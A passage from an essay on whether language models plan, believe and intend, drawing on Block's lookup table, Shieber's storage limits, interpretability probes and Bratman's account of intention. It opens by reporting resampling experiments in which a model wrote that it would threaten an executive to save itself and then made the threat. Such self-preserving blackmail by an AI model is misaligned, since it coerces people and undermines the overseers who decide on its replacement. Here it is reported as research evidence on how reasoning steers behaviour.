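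In these runs, the model's stated plan guided its conduct much more than its stated motive did. The model wrote that it would threaten the executive to save itself, and it did make the threat, but probably not for that reason.

The same study suggests that some earlier experiments underestimated how much written reasoning affects what a model does. Researchers had often inserted their own sentences into the reasoning and found that the model ignored them. Macar and colleagues also found that expressions of doubt or ethical concern had little effect when the researchers wrote them. But when they resampled until the model produced such a sentence itself, the rate of blackmail fell much further, in some cases to zero.

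### Which plan the model follows

Keshet dismisses written reasoning as more text from the same source. Unfaithful reasoning does not support him, because reasoning can misrepresent how a model reached its answer only if the model reached it in some other way. When Claude wrote 0.8 for the cosine, the suggested answer was already shaping the step that was supposed to produce that answer. The answer was a hidden plan in the same sense as "rabbit", which shaped the words leading up to it. A probe that predicts an answer early is, on its own, weaker evidence of a plan.

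The cosine example also shows why researchers can't assume that a model is following the plan it writes down. To find out which plan it is following, they have to change the written one and see whether the outcome changes too.

Written plans are most likely to guide a model when a task needs more steps than the layers can hold and several methods are open. For example, an agent that spends hours repairing a large program might note at the start that it will fix the database code before updating the tests. If the note is still in the network's input hours later, it can keep the agent from starting on the tests too soon. It then limits the options for later decisions, as intentions do in the philosopher Michael Bratman's account. The resampling studies covered single problems and one-off decisions, so they don't measure how well such notes guide an agent over hours of work. A researcher could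 test this by changing the note partway through and checking whether the order of the work changes too.

An agent that follows its written plan might still lean towards a particular tool before reasoning about which one to use. The plan would then determine the order of the repairs, but the agent would come up with some of its reasons for individual steps after it had already decided on them.

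## A lookup table with the same outputs

If a language model is only a fixed function of its input, someone with unlimited paper could replace it with a table that lists the model's output for every input. A table doesn't seem to think, so a sceptic may ask why the model should be any different. The philosopher Ned Block described such a table, which could hold a conversation, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). His table has become a standard example in arguments about whether outputs alone can show that a machine thinks.

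### Aunt Bertha on tape

Block starts from the Turing Test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and the machine passes if the judge can't tell which is which. English has a finite number of words and people type at a limited speed, so only a finite number of conversations fit into an hour. In principle, a huge team of programmers could list them all and keep those in which one party always responds sensibly. To make the replies convincing, the programmers might choose the ones Block's Aunt Bertha would give.

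The machine is very simple. When the judge types a sentence A, it finds the recorded conversations that begin with A, picks one at random, and types its second sentence, B. When the judge answers with C, it finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, picks one of those, and types its fourth sentence.

Block argues against the view that intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever anyone might type. By intelligence he means having thought or reason at all, not being cleverer than someone else. His machine has this capacity, but he thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because if it makes a good pun, one of its programmers thought of it. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it, a doctrine he calls psychologism.

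Block rejects the obvious objection that, by this reasoning, any machine's intelligence belongs to its programmers. He argues that if programmers instead build in general methods for learning and solving problems, they have not thought of the machine's answers themselves, so the intelligence in those answers is the machine's own, just as a child's intelligence is her own however much her parents did to develop it.

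He also denies that he is inventing a new meaning for "intelligent". In one of his examples, Jones plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. Every move is excellent and Jones seems to be a genius, but people who find out about the copying stop treating his play as evidence of intelligence.

Block adds in a footnote that the machine would be just as unintelligent if its tape had come into existence by a cosmic accident, with no programmers to copy, so copying is not the whole explanation. The machine lacks enough "richness" in its processing. He admits he can't say exactly what this richness is, but he doesn't think it has to be human. Martians whose minds worked quite differently from ours could still be intelligent.

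### A table made from a mind

McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, doubts that the table is obviously mindless. If cognitive scientists wrote a program that models a human mind, automatic optimisation rules could turn it into a table by working out every reply in advance, without anyone having to think up the replies. McDermott argues that if the original program had mental states, the optimised version should have them too. The table would also have to reproduce Aunt Bertha's pauses, because a judge would notice if she divided 40,803 by 203 as quickly as she added 347 and 702.

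This is a good reason not to judge the table by the simple program that searches it. But rules that preserve a program's outputs need not preserve the steps that led to them. If someone ran Claude 3.5 Haiku on every possible text up to some length and recorded each next-token distribution, a program that sampled from this table would write the same couplets with the same probabilities. In the network, a representation of "rabbit" at the line break helps to produce "like" a few words later. The table's row for the text ending in "His hunger was" only gives "like" a probability. Nothing in that row stands for "rabbit", so a researcher could not change the planned word and get a different line that leads up to it. Any planning happened while the network was being run to fill in the table.

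So two systems can compute the same function even though only one of them has a hidden plan. The sceptic is right that good couplets alone don't prove that their writer planned them. But the comparison also undermines the argument from fixed functions, because a system can compute that function and still have a plan. To rule out plans in the network, the sceptic has to show that something is missing from the way it computes its outputs.

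### Too large for the universe

Block considers the objection that his machine would have to be impossibly large. He took an estimate that English has about $10^{30}$ grammatical sentences of 20 words and assumed, for the sake of argument, that $10^{15}$ of them make sense. An hour's conversation might contain 100 such sentences, which gives

$$(10^{15})^{100} = 10^{1500}$$

possible conversations, more than there are particles in the universe. He replies that this doesn't matter, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is. If intelligence simply were the capacity to respond sensibly, an unintelligent machine with that capacity would be a contradiction, and a coherent description of one is enough to show that it isn't. He adds that the machine might even be physically possible, for instance if some matter in the universe is infinitely divisible, so that a small space could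 hold any amount of information.

Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, calculated how long a conversation such a machine could physically sustain. If speech carries $\beta$ bits of information per second, the number of possible conversations doubles with every additional bit. A spherical machine of radius $r$ that can store $\alpha r^3$ bits then runs out of room after

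$$t = \frac{\log_2(\alpha r^3)}{\beta}$$

seconds. Shieber made very generous assumptions. He allowed one bit of storage in every cube with sides of one Planck length, a distance far smaller than an atomic nucleus, and he put speech at about 17 bits per second. A machine the size of the universe would last about 37 seconds. Making the universe ten times as old, and its radius ten times as large, would add little more than half a second, because every extra second of talk multiplies the table by about 100,000. Signals also take time to cross the machine, which reduces the limit to about 27 seconds, and a stricter physical limit on storage reduces it to about 18. With a terabit in each cubic centimetre, a machine a mile in radius would last less than six seconds.

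These results matter for judging real machines, though they don't refute Block's claim about the concept of intelligence. McDermott reports a reply by Copeland and Proudfoot that Turing never defined thinking. On their reading, he claimed only that, in the actual world, a machine that did well in his test would think, so a machine that can't exist in the actual world is no counterexample. *Understanding AI* (2024) accepts that a humanlike table is only logically possible, but still takes it to show that behavioural tests can never completely rule out a "semantic zombie", which converses without understanding anything.

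An hour of sensible conversation doesn't logically guarantee thought, but it is overwhelming evidence that the speaker isn't using a complete table. The speaker could still be using a mixture of methods. Block suggests that a smaller table combined with a collection of tricks might do as well as ordinary people, who misread questions, get bored and change the subject.

### Counting texts

The same kind of calculation shows that a language model isn't a complete table either. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the number of different texts that are 20 tokens long is

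$$50{,}000^{20} \approx 9.5 \times 10^{93}$$

or about $10^{94}$. A network with a trillion parameters has $10^{12}$ adjustable numbers, so there are about $10^{82}$ of these texts for each parameter. Nearly all of them are gibberish, but leaving out the gibberish doesn't save the table. If only ten tokens made sense at each position, there would still be $10^{20}$ texts, or a hundred million for each parameter, and many prompts are far longer than 20 tokens. The network returns a next-token distribution for any of these texts. It can't have stored a separate answer for each, so it has to compute them.

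*Representation in large language models* (2025) illustrates this with a multiplication table from 1 × 1 to 12 × 12. The table has no answer for 13 × 12, so a system that gets new products right must be doing something other than looking them up. Language models memorise some passages word for word. But Millière and Buckner cite evidence that their capacity to memorise is limited and that they produce text found nowhere in their training data, so they are not literally lookup tables of the kind Block described.

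But computing an answer is a low standard, since a program that always predicts "the" has an answer for all $10^{94}$ texts. Block describes a more interesting example, Joseph Weizenbaum's program from the 1960s that imitated a psychiatrist in about two hundred lines of code. It looked for key words and ranked them, with "father" above "everybody", so it might respond to "My father is afraid of everybody" by asking what else came to mind when the person thought of their father. If it found no key word, it could return to an earlier remark or use a stock reply. This general procedure can respond to sentences nobody anticipated, but it involves no plan for the conversation and, in Block's view, no intelligence.

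The counting argument therefore shows that a model has some general procedure, and the quality of its answers suggests that the procedure is much better than Weizenbaum's. Researchers have to look inside the model to find out what the procedure is. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024) describes a small network that Nanda and colleagues trained to add as people do on a clock face, where nine plus five is two. At first it answered every training example correctly but did badly on new ones, so it had in effect memorised a table. After much more training, it also got the new sums right. Nanda and colleagues found that it now placed the numbers on a circle and added them by moving round it, and that training had removed the part that relied on memory.

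Success on new cases doesn't always come from such a tidy method. Another network, Othello-GPT, learned the board game Othello from lists of moves. Goldstein and Levinstein report that when researchers left out all training games with one of the four possible opening moves, the network did equally well on games that began with that move, so it couldn't have memorised them. But Millière and Buckner report later work suggesting that it uses a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of local and sometimes conflicting rules. They find no evidence that it plays out sequences of future moves to find a way to win. Since Othello-GPT generalises to unfamiliar games without showing any sign of planning ahead, an argument about the number of possible texts couldn't replace the interventions that provide the evidence for plans in Haiku's couplet.

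### Brains also have fixed rules

A person's next words depend on what they have just heard and on the state of their brain, including their memories and mood. If the laws of physics determine the outcome, the brain computes a function from its state and input to an output. If the laws leave something to chance, the function gives a probability for each possible output, as a language model's does. Block describes human capacities in roughly this way, as a set of conditions stating which output follows from a given internal state and input.

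Suppose a technician could restore a woman's brain to its exact state before a phone call and play her the same call again. She would respond the same way each time, or each possible response would have the same probability. Nobody would conclude from this that she hadn't thought about the call. Running a model twice on the same prompt is similar, so getting the same distribution both times can't show that the model has no thoughts.

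In reality, her brain never returns to its state on Monday morning, because everything she does changes it. A model starts each new conversation with the same weights, but its activations change during the conversation. If a user says that a "blick" is a teapot without a lid, the model can use the word correctly from then on. The weights stay the same, and the definition is kept in the text and the stored keys and values. In a new conversation, the model won't know the word unless the program supplies the earlier text again.

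Some people with brain damage are in a partly similar position. After surgeons removed parts of Henry Molaison's brain in 1953 to treat his epilepsy, he could hold a conversation but forgot it soon afterwards. He clearly had thoughts during the conversation and could intend to finish a sentence, so forming new long-term memories of events isn't necessary for thinking.

The comparison has limits. Molaison remembered much of his earlier life and could still learn some skills. Over several days he got better at tracing a shape in a mirror, although he didn't remember practising. So his brain could still change, unlike a model's frozen weights. But it is hard to see why his understanding of a joke should have depended on whether his drawing would later improve.

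A sceptic who thinks that having thoughts depends on continued learning needs a theory that makes such learning necessary. Most theories in this debate don't. On one view Block discusses, intelligence consists in having beliefs and desires that change in response to one another and to the senses, but these changes could happen in temporary states. Under interpretationism, it is enough that supposing a system has beliefs and intentions explains its behaviour well. Block's own requirement of richness might include learning, but he leaves this open.

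Patrick Butlin's account of agency comes closer to supporting the sceptic. As Millière and Buckner summarise it, a system is an agent if it can learn to select outputs that help it achieve a goal over several steps. Read strictly, this could mean that a model stops being an agent when its training ends. But Millière and Buckner think that models trained on human preferences arguably qualify, as do systems with added memory, so on their reading past learning can be enough. The strict reading also oddly implies that a chess player who lost the ability to improve in the middle of a game would stop being an agent, even though she still chose her moves in order to win.

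### What training selects for

Other theories make past learning essential to having thoughts about anything. They are meant to explain how a thought can be wrong. Suppose a state in a frog's brain occurs when a fly passes and occasionally when a bee does. If the state were about whatever causes it, it would be about flies or bees, and the frog could never be wrong. Philosophers such as Ruth Millikan and Fred Dretske argue that what a state is about depends on its function. The frog's ancestors survived because the state helped them catch flies, so its function is to detect flies, and the frog makes a mistake when a bee triggers it.

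Learning can supply functions too. According to Goldstein and Levinstein, Dretske holds that what a state represents depends on the information it carries at the end of the relevant learning period. On this view, a model's states can still represent things after its learning has ended. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training is a selection process in the required sense, because it keeps the weights that reduce error, much as evolution keeps traits that help animals reproduce. They see no reason why it should matter that mutations are random while training adjusts weights in a chosen direction, since evolution and training both determine what counts as working properly.

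If training gives a network's states functions, the network should sometimes make mistakes because one of those states is wrong. Millière and Buckner explain how to test this. Suppose a model writes a plural verb after a singular subject. A researcher can use a probe to check whether the model's activations represent the subject as plural. If they do, and changing them to represent it as singular makes the model write the correct verb, the misrepresentation probably caused the error.

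Grammatical number is a property of words, though. Millière and Buckner report Butlin's objection that predicting tokens doesn't seem to give a network's states functions that concern the world outside the text. The only function of a state that is active for "Texas" might be to predict which words people write near "Texas".

Goldstein and Levinstein reply that representing physics could be a good way to predict a physics textbook, and if so, training would select for it. The comparison with evolution partly supports them. Natural selection favours only reproduction, yet these theories allow a frog to represent flies. But a frog gains nothing from a fly that isn't there, whereas pretraining rewards a model for predicting false sentences as much as true ones. If most writers repeat a myth about Napoleon's height, the model will predict their text better by tracking the myth than by tracking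 his real height.

Post-training offers a better answer. Millière and Buckner report an argument by Mollo and Millière that training on human preferences selects internal states partly because they help produce factually accurate answers, which would give those states functions concerning the world. The strength of this argument depends on what the raters know, since a rater who believes the myth about Napoleon will reward the model for repeating it. Training that rewards a model only when the program it writes passes its tests selects more directly for getting something right.

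A theory based on history also has a consequence that many people find hard to accept. Suppose a cosmic accident produced a network with exactly the same weights as Claude. It would write the same couplets using the same activations, but on this theory its states would have no functions and would represent nothing, because nothing had selected those weights. Block's remark about the accidental tape suggests otherwise, because he judges a machine by its processing, whatever its origin. Anyone who thinks the accidental network would plan its couplets just as Claude does can't hold that planning requires a history of selection.

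For those who do accept the condition, the objection about prediction threatens hidden plans less than beliefs about Texas. The plan in the couplet concerns a word, and training on text clearly selects for states that keep track of words. Plans face a different difficulty, because during pretraining the network only predicts a human writer's next word rather than writing its own. If it represents "rabbit" at a line break, that state's function is to forecast someone else's rhyme. Forms of post-training that reward a model for its own text could give a similar state the function of bringing the rhyme about, which is much closer to a plan. The couplet experiments tested Haiku only after all its training, so they show what the "rabbit" features do but not which of these functions they have.

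## Invented names and game moves as evidence of belief and intention

The claim that a model borrows everything it means from people is hardest to defend for a word nobody had used before. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, had GPT-4 choose any real historical figure, invent a new name for that person and relate some facts. GPT-4 wrote about "Marion Starlight", who was born in the 18th century, attacked the French monarchy in a famous pamphlet, became involved in the Committee of Public Safety, and was executed during the Thermidorian Reaction. The description plausibly fits Robespierre. If GPT-4 invented the name, nobody in its training data had used it for him, so GPT-4 can't have copied the name's reference from people.

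### How copied words keep their meaning

The example threatens bibliotechnism, the view that a model is a cultural technology like a library and has no beliefs, desires or intentions. On this view, a model's text can have only derivative meaning, which comes from words written by someone who had such mental states. Suppose the wind blows a page of a Shakespeare biography into a faulty photocopier, which copies it. Nobody meant to copy the page, but "Shakespeare" on the copy still refers to the poet, because a causal chain links it to the word the biographer wrote.

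Models also write sentences that appear nowhere in their training data. To explain how these could have derivative meaning, Lederman and Mahowald start with a program that picks single words at random from human text. When it picks "Shakespeare", the word refers to the poet. But if it happens to produce "Shakespeare was born in 1564", they think the sentence as a whole means nothing, like a sentence formed in sand by the wind. A better program takes a real sentence and swaps one name for another. Its "Plato was born in 1564" is false but meaningful, because the program reliably preserves the structure of the original sentence.

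They argue that a language model does something similar on a much larger scale. It writes intelligible text because it was trained on intelligible text that people wrote, and it would write gibberish if trained on gibberish. It can therefore pass on both the meanings of words and whatever joins them into sentences.

This explains most of what a chatbot writes, but not "Marion Starlight", because the name has no original use to trace. Lederman and Mahowald give a harder case, an imagined task in which a model makes a new picture out of typed characters, names its parts and uses those names to describe it. Unlike Robespierre, who appears in the training data, the parts of the picture didn't exist until the model drew them. Lederman and Mahowald infer from other studies that models could do this, but they don't report a trial.

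### Whose intention fixes a new name

Lederman and Mahowald use a standard theory, taken from Saul Kripke, on which introducing a name requires an intention. A girl who points at a stray cat and says "Let's call him Biscuit" names that cat because it is the one she means. If GPT-4 can have intentions, it could have named Robespierre in the same way. If it can't, the name must depend on someone else's intention, and Lederman and Mahowald consider four candidates.

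The people who rated the model's answers in post-training might supply it. But models without this training also write text that seems meaningful, and they could probably do the task well enough.

The intentions of the company that built the model might give its invented names their meaning. A thermometer can show a temperature that nobody has thought about, because its maker intended its numbers to stand for temperatures in general. But two teams could build the same network, one as a chatbot and the other only to measure the probabilities of sentences. It would be odd if only the chatbot's invented names meant anything.

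The user might intend the new name to refer to whoever the text describes. But a program that sends random prompts could send this one by chance, and the reply would still seem to be about Robespierre.

The remaining candidate is the reader, which Lederman and Mahowald consider the most promising. The problem is that a reader can also find meaning in wind-blown sand. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever avoid this by tying meaning to what a reader could learn from the text, since nobody learns anything from marks made by the wind. But suppose a species of frog had evolved to croak something like "rain" before wet nights. English speakers could learn about the weather from the croak, but it wouldn't be an English word.

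These arguments all rely on judgements about strange cases, and a committed bibliotechnist could reject some of them. Lederman and Mahowald have some sympathy with a simpler defence, which accepts that most of a model's text has derivative meaning but denies that its invented names mean anything. They conclude only that the problem is some evidence that models have intentions.

The guessing games give another reason for caution. On the standard theory, a speaker must already have the intention when introducing the name, but a chatbot that claims to have an object in mind has usually not chosen one. If GPT-4 had written only that Marion Starlight was born in the 18th century, it might have gone on to describe Robespierre in one run and Marie Antoinette in another. Researchers could test this by cutting the text after its first sentence and having the model continue it many times. The picture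 avoids this problem because it is already in the text when the model names its parts.

Whether models can intend to refer also depends on how much such an intention requires. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, consider a "lightweight" intention to use a word as one's language community does, which a speaker could have without being aware of it. They think ants clearly lack it and leave the question open for models. Someone could argue that models lack it because intending requires, say, consciousness or goals of one's own. Mandelkern and Linzen warn against holding models to a higher standard than children, who may have no clear idea of their language community but still refer to things. This lightweight intention helps more with "Shakespeare" than with "Marion Starlight", because no community uses the invented name yet.

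### Beliefs as the best explanation of behaviour

Whether GPT-4 could have meant Robespierre depends on what an intention is. The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the term "intentional stance" for treating a system as a rational agent and predicting what it will do from its beliefs and desires. People take this stance when they expect a chess computer to protect its queen, although few know how its program works. Interpretationism, a view associated with Dennett and Donald Davidson, goes further and holds that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if supposing that it does explains its behaviour well.

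Lederman and Mahowald use three tests of a good explanation:

- Accuracy: its predictions are mostly right.
- Power: it makes predictions in many circumstances that can be specified independently.
- Tractability: the predictions are easy to work out.

Saying that an apple wants to fall is easy but predicts nothing, because we can only find out when it wants to fall by watching it fall. Saying that a woman wants coffee is much more useful, because it lets us predict that she will buy a cup, that she won't want another after drinking several, and that she may want one again tomorrow. Atomic physics would be more accurate, but nobody could use it to predict when she will want coffee.

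Suppose a user tells a model that Lu is a professor of French history and asks what Lu is like. The model answers that Lu does research, holds office hours and reads French. The network's weights explain this answer completely, but no one could derive it from them by hand. It is much easier to explain the answer by supposing that the model believes Lu is a professor of French history and has some general beliefs about such professors. Even if the model makes up the claim that Lu teaches at Harvard, we can predict from this supposed belief that it will put Lu's office in Cambridge. If the model contradicted itself about everything, an interpretationist would conclude that it had no beliefs.

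The main objection is that behaviour can't distinguish a thinker from Block's lookup table. Interpretationists can deny that Weizenbaum's imitation psychiatrist has beliefs, however many people it fools, because its blunders can be predicted from its rules but not from a theory about its beliefs. But a complete table never blunders, so they have to grant it beliefs or concede that inner workings matter. They can reply that no such table could exist, so they have less need to make that concession when judging real systems. They can also point out that people correctly attributed beliefs to one another for thousands of years while holding mistaken views about the brain.

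By this standard, beliefs are common. Lederman and Mahowald note that on many philosophical views, fish and spiders have them too. Saying that a model has beliefs in this sense doesn't imply that it is conscious or especially intelligent.

### Dispositions and changing one's mind

A closely related view, dispositionalism, says that an agent believes something if it is disposed to behave as if it were true. One objection is that a belief doesn't determine behaviour on its own. A man who believes that it is raining will take an umbrella if he wants to stay dry, but not if he likes getting wet. Goldstein and Levinstein quote Robert Stalnaker's answer, which defines belief and desire together. To desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. To believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if that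 belief and one's others were true. A single sentence is therefore much weaker evidence of belief than a long series of actions that fit together.

Grace Helton's account of belief seems to rule out beliefs in a model with frozen weights. She argues that anyone who has a belief ought to change it when faced with strong evidence against it, and that nobody ought to do what they can't do. So if someone can't revise a state in response to evidence, it isn't a belief. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that a model still learns within a conversation, so its temporary activations can be beliefs in Helton's sense even if the information stored in its weights can't.

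### Moves in bargaining games

A disposition to act requires actions, and most models only write text. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that some models control machines. Google's PaLM-E, for example, directed a robotic arm to pick out a bag of potato chips when a user asked for it. More importantly, they add, people do a great deal by writing, and someone who could act only through text messages could still have beliefs and desires.

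Games are useful because each written move has consequences. In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to split some money, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. Goldstein and Levinstein cite experiments by Mei and colleagues in which ChatGPT's earlier role affected its later moves. The version based on GPT-3 tended to offer more as proposer after playing the responder, while the GPT-4 version made the same offer as before. The GPT-4 version tended to ask for less as responder after playing the proposer.

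Goldstein and Levinstein take this as a sign that models can use game theory to deal with other agents, though they consider the evidence suggestive rather than decisive. The larger offer looks like planning, since a player who has played the responder may realise that a low offer is likely to be refused. But the earlier round is part of the text the model is continuing, and numbers or talk of fairness in that text could have raised the next offer without the model considering what the other player would do. Both models are also several generations old.

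An experimenter could separate these explanations by telling the proposer that the other player is a program that accepts every offer. A proposer that wanted money and had offered half only to avoid a refusal should now offer almost nothing, while one that wanted a fair split should still offer half. Replacing the money with grapes, or rewriting the rules in a different style, should make much less difference to either. If these changes altered the offers as much as the change of opponent did, a goal would be a poor explanation of how the model plays.

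Goldstein and Levinstein propose a similar test. They think the crucial question is whether a model's outputs are stable enough that goals best explain them, and they suggest measuring how its strategies in games change under different prompts.

### Agents with a job to do

Goldstein and Levinstein find more striking evidence in coding agents, models with access to files and programming tools. These agents divide a large task into smaller ones, write and test code, and try something else when a plan fails. They often write out a list of steps and then follow it. A natural explanation is that the agent believes, for example, that the tests are failing, wants them to pass, and intends to fix the database first.

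Two features of these agents complicate that explanation. First, the user sets the goal. *The Singleton Fallacy* (2021) made a similar point about earlier models, saying that such a model has "no will or intent of its own" because a human operator usually supplies the purpose. But a builder who follows an architect's drawings still intends to lay the bricks. Who set a goal matters to whether it is the agent's own, but it doesn't show that the agent has no goal. Second, agents usually start each session with no memory of the previous one. This limits how long their beliefs can last, but not whether they have any during a session.

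Goldstein and Levinstein's remaining complication is more serious. They cite Millière's argument that post-training gives models shallow tendencies, which depend heavily on the prompt, rather than a real ability to deliberate about norms. Pretraining, post-training, the developer's instructions and the user's request all influence what an agent does, and the agent may have no single ordering of goals. In that case, a list of its desires would be little help in predicting what it will do next.

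They regard this kind of instability as potentially the greatest threat to the view that models have beliefs and desires, and they sketch two defences. The first is that each conversation produces a separate agent. An agent that plays chess on Tuesday may try consistently to win without caring about the poetry the same model wrote on Monday. This defence is testable because the goal still has to explain many different moves within the conversation. It doesn't work for an agent whose strategy changes halfway through a game because the user rephrased a question.

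The other defence is that a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, produces all the different outputs, and that a model that contradicts itself may be lying. This could be true, but if an observer can tell what pleases a user only by looking at what the model wrote, the goal predicts nothing. The defence needs an independent measure of what the user wants, and cases where pleasing the user would lead to a different answer from simply continuing the text.

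### Inner states with the right content and the right job

Representationalists such as Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske hold that belief requires more than behaviour. On their view, believing that the bakery is shut means having an inner state that represents the bakery as shut and plays the right causal role, for example by combining with a desire for bread to produce a trip to the supermarket. Critics object that this makes belief depend on inner machinery that people never check when they attribute beliefs to one another. A representationalist can answer that behaviour is usually good evidence of the inner state but distinct from it, just as a fever is distinct from the infection it indicates.

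For models, researchers can look for such a state directly. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, describe four conditions that Herrmann and Levinstein proposed for calling a representation a belief:

- Accuracy: such representations are generally true, in a way that helps to explain the system's success.
- Coherence: they fit together logically.
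- Uniformity: they work in the same way across different subjects.
- Use: they guide what the system does.

Most of the research uses probes to look for differences between a model's activations on true statements, such as "China is bigger than the Vatican", and on false ones, such as "Russia is smaller than Hungary". An early probe by Azaria and Mitchell failed when Levinstein and Herrmann tested it on sentences containing "not", so it had not detected truth in general. Marks and Tegmark later found a clearer pattern in larger models and could change that pattern to make a model treat a true statement as false. Bürger and colleagues found two directions in the activations that track truth, but only one works the same way for new kinds of statement. Friedman and Duede see no consensus yet on whether models have beliefs.

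Their main worry is that a probe can't distinguish belief from what Michael Bratman calls acceptance. A barrister may treat her client's innocence as settled throughout a trial without believing in it. She accepts it because of her job, and would stop relying on it if she were deciding whether to lend the client money. A belief responds to evidence and stays much the same across situations, while an acceptance depends on what is at stake. A model's beliefs and its acceptances could each be logically consistent and guide its answers, so a probe might respond to either.

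The use condition can also fail when a probe succeeds. Kwon (2026), in *They Infer What You Meant*, reports that models represent the purpose behind a user's message more reliably than they act on it. For example, when someone shares a finished project, a model may respond by criticising the code. The model represents what the user wanted, but that representation doesn't guide its response as a belief about the user should.

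Goldstein and Levinstein are nevertheless more optimistic about settling the question for representationalists than for interpretationists, because researchers have complete access to a model's activations but only limited evidence about its behaviour. The worry about acceptance is a reason to use both kinds of evidence. An experimenter could ask the same factual question in a quiz and in a medical emergency and record the activations each time. If the model represented a claim as true in the quiz but not in the emergency, with no new evidence against it, the state would look more like an acceptance than a belief.

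### Intentions that close a question

Bratman's planning theory is about intention in particular. Suppose a woman decides on Monday to take the train to Lyon on Friday. The decision settles how she will travel, so she stops comparing the train with the car. She won't reconsider it without a good reason. It also limits her later options, so she turns down a dinner at home that Friday. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), which follows Bratman, adds that a person who intends something has to work out how to achieve it and keeps track of whether they are succeeding. The woman may also expect the journey to tire her without intending to get tired.

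The philosopher Iwan Williams used Bratman's theory to look for intentions inside language models, in work that Friedman and Duede summarise. He considered two kinds of representation: output features, such as the "rabbit" feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku, and function vectors, which represent tasks. For example, if a prompt gives the pairs "hot, cold" and "tall, short" and then the word "early", the model has to work out that the task is to give opposites. To build a function vector, researchers find the attention heads that matter most for the task, average each head's output over many such prompts, and add the averages together. The resulting vector makes the model perform the task.

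| Feature of an intention | Williams's finding |
|---|---|
| Its function is to bring something about | Plausibly present in both |
| It can concern something later | Present, at least ten tokens ahead |
| Its content can be abstract, so that different outcomes satisfy it | Present in both |
| It commits its owner to one option | Doubtful, because rival options still influence the output |
| It fits into a wider system of plans | Only partly present |

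Williams concludes that if these states are intentions, they are so in a different sense from ours. Friedman and Duede object to how he treats commitment, because people often choose a plan that leaves a good alternative open. The woman might buy a refundable ticket in case of a strike, so the possibility of driving influences how she carries out her plan to take the train. A second rhyme that influences a couplet could play a similar role.

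They are right that an active alternative doesn't rule out commitment, since the woman with the refundable ticket has still decided to take the train. But the couplet experiments don't show that Haiku had decided on "rabbit". A commitment should make the ending harder to change. Suppose that slightly strengthening the "habit" features at the line break is enough to change the ending. If the model then commits to "rabbit", the same intervention should fail a word or two later, even when the words written in between suit both endings equally well. If it still works, the model has a preference that a small change can reverse.

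Bratman's standard can seem too strict, because people also act intentionally without having planned to. A driver who swerves to miss a dog does so intentionally, though she never decided to beforehand. The theory's defenders can reply that it describes intentions about the future, which are the ones at issue when people ask whether a model plans. A model that failed to meet the standard might still act intentionally in the way the driver does.

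Sceptics think models fall well short of having intentions as humans do. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) illustrates their argument with a philosophy professor whose intention to teach her students contains smaller ones, such as explaining an objection to utilitarianism. Her intentions are stable and fit rationally with one another and with her beliefs. Sceptics argue that a model may coordinate what it writes within one session but lacks a lasting hierarchy of aims. Coding agents have since weakened this argument, because their written plans have smaller steps nested inside larger ones. To test whether those plans are also stable, experimenters could give an agent weak reasons to abandon them.

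### Joining the inside and the outside

In his 2025 paper *Propositional Interpretability in AI*, David Chalmers calls the project of understanding AI systems through attitudes such as belief and desire "propositional interpretability". Knowing that a "Paris" feature is active isn't enough for this, because the model might believe that the user lives in Paris, doubt it or want to recommend a hotel there.

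Friedman and Duede argue that researchers can't close this gap by studying activations alone, and they give an example from neuroscience. Some fish produce weak electric fields to find things in the dark, and they change their signals when another fish comes close enough to interfere. Scientists had studied this response by applying electrical signals to the whole fish. After watching the fish hunt, they realised that such broad signals mostly come from other fish, while prey produce narrow ones. When they applied narrow signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism they would have missed with broad signals alone.

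They describe conversation as a model's natural environment and suggest varying the model's training and standing instructions, the kind of request, the tools it can use and how much of the earlier conversation it can access. They think this kind of study can answer many practical questions, such as when to trust a model, even if nobody settles whether it has mental states.

Their argument is convincing for the difference between belief and acceptance, which depends on how a state varies with the situation. It is less convincing as a reason to put behaviour first in every case. Researchers needed behaviour to suggest a good question about the network, but reading finished couplets would not have shown them whether Haiku improvised its rhymes. They found out by changing its activations.

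*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent that has to reach a target square on a grid. The paper compares the agent's moves with the best possible ones as the grid size and number of obstacles change, and also examines the agent's internal representations. A goal better explains the agent's route if the agent both adapts to new obstacles and represents the square it is heading for. The explanation would be stronger still if changing that representation sent the agent to a different square.

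### The case for a complete mind, and a sceptic's reply

Cappelen and Dever (2025) argue in *Going Whole Hog* that most of this caution is unnecessary. They begin with what anyone can observe. Asked to plan a weekend in Paris, ChatGPT understands the request and suggests what to do and in what order. If the user corrects a mistake, it acknowledges the mistake and revises its answer.

They then argue that one mental capacity brings others with it. Anything that reliably answers questions about a subject knows things about it, and anything that knows something also believes it. Answering is an action, actions involve intentions, and intentions come with goals. Anything that can choose actions to reach its goals can reason. They conclude that ChatGPT is a full linguistic and cognitive agent, on a par with humans. They think it is enough that the steps are reasonable, even if they aren't true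 by definition, and that only strong contrary evidence would justify rejecting them.

They compare calling a chatbot just autocomplete to calling a hundred-dollar bill just dyed cotton and linen. They answer the objection that chatbots make bizarre mistakes by pointing out that small children also invent facts and walk away in the middle of a conversation, yet nobody doubts that children have minds.

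A sceptic should question the starting point. A pocket calculator reliably answers questions about multiplication, yet few people think it knows or intends anything. Cappelen and Dever could reply that a calculator doesn't explain its answers or correct itself when someone objects, and that their case rests on many abilities that support one another. That is a fair reply about calculators, but the guessing games are harder to answer. An ordinary observer would conclude that a chatbot playing twenty questions has chosen an object and intends to answer questions about it, but experiments show that it usually hasn't chosen one.

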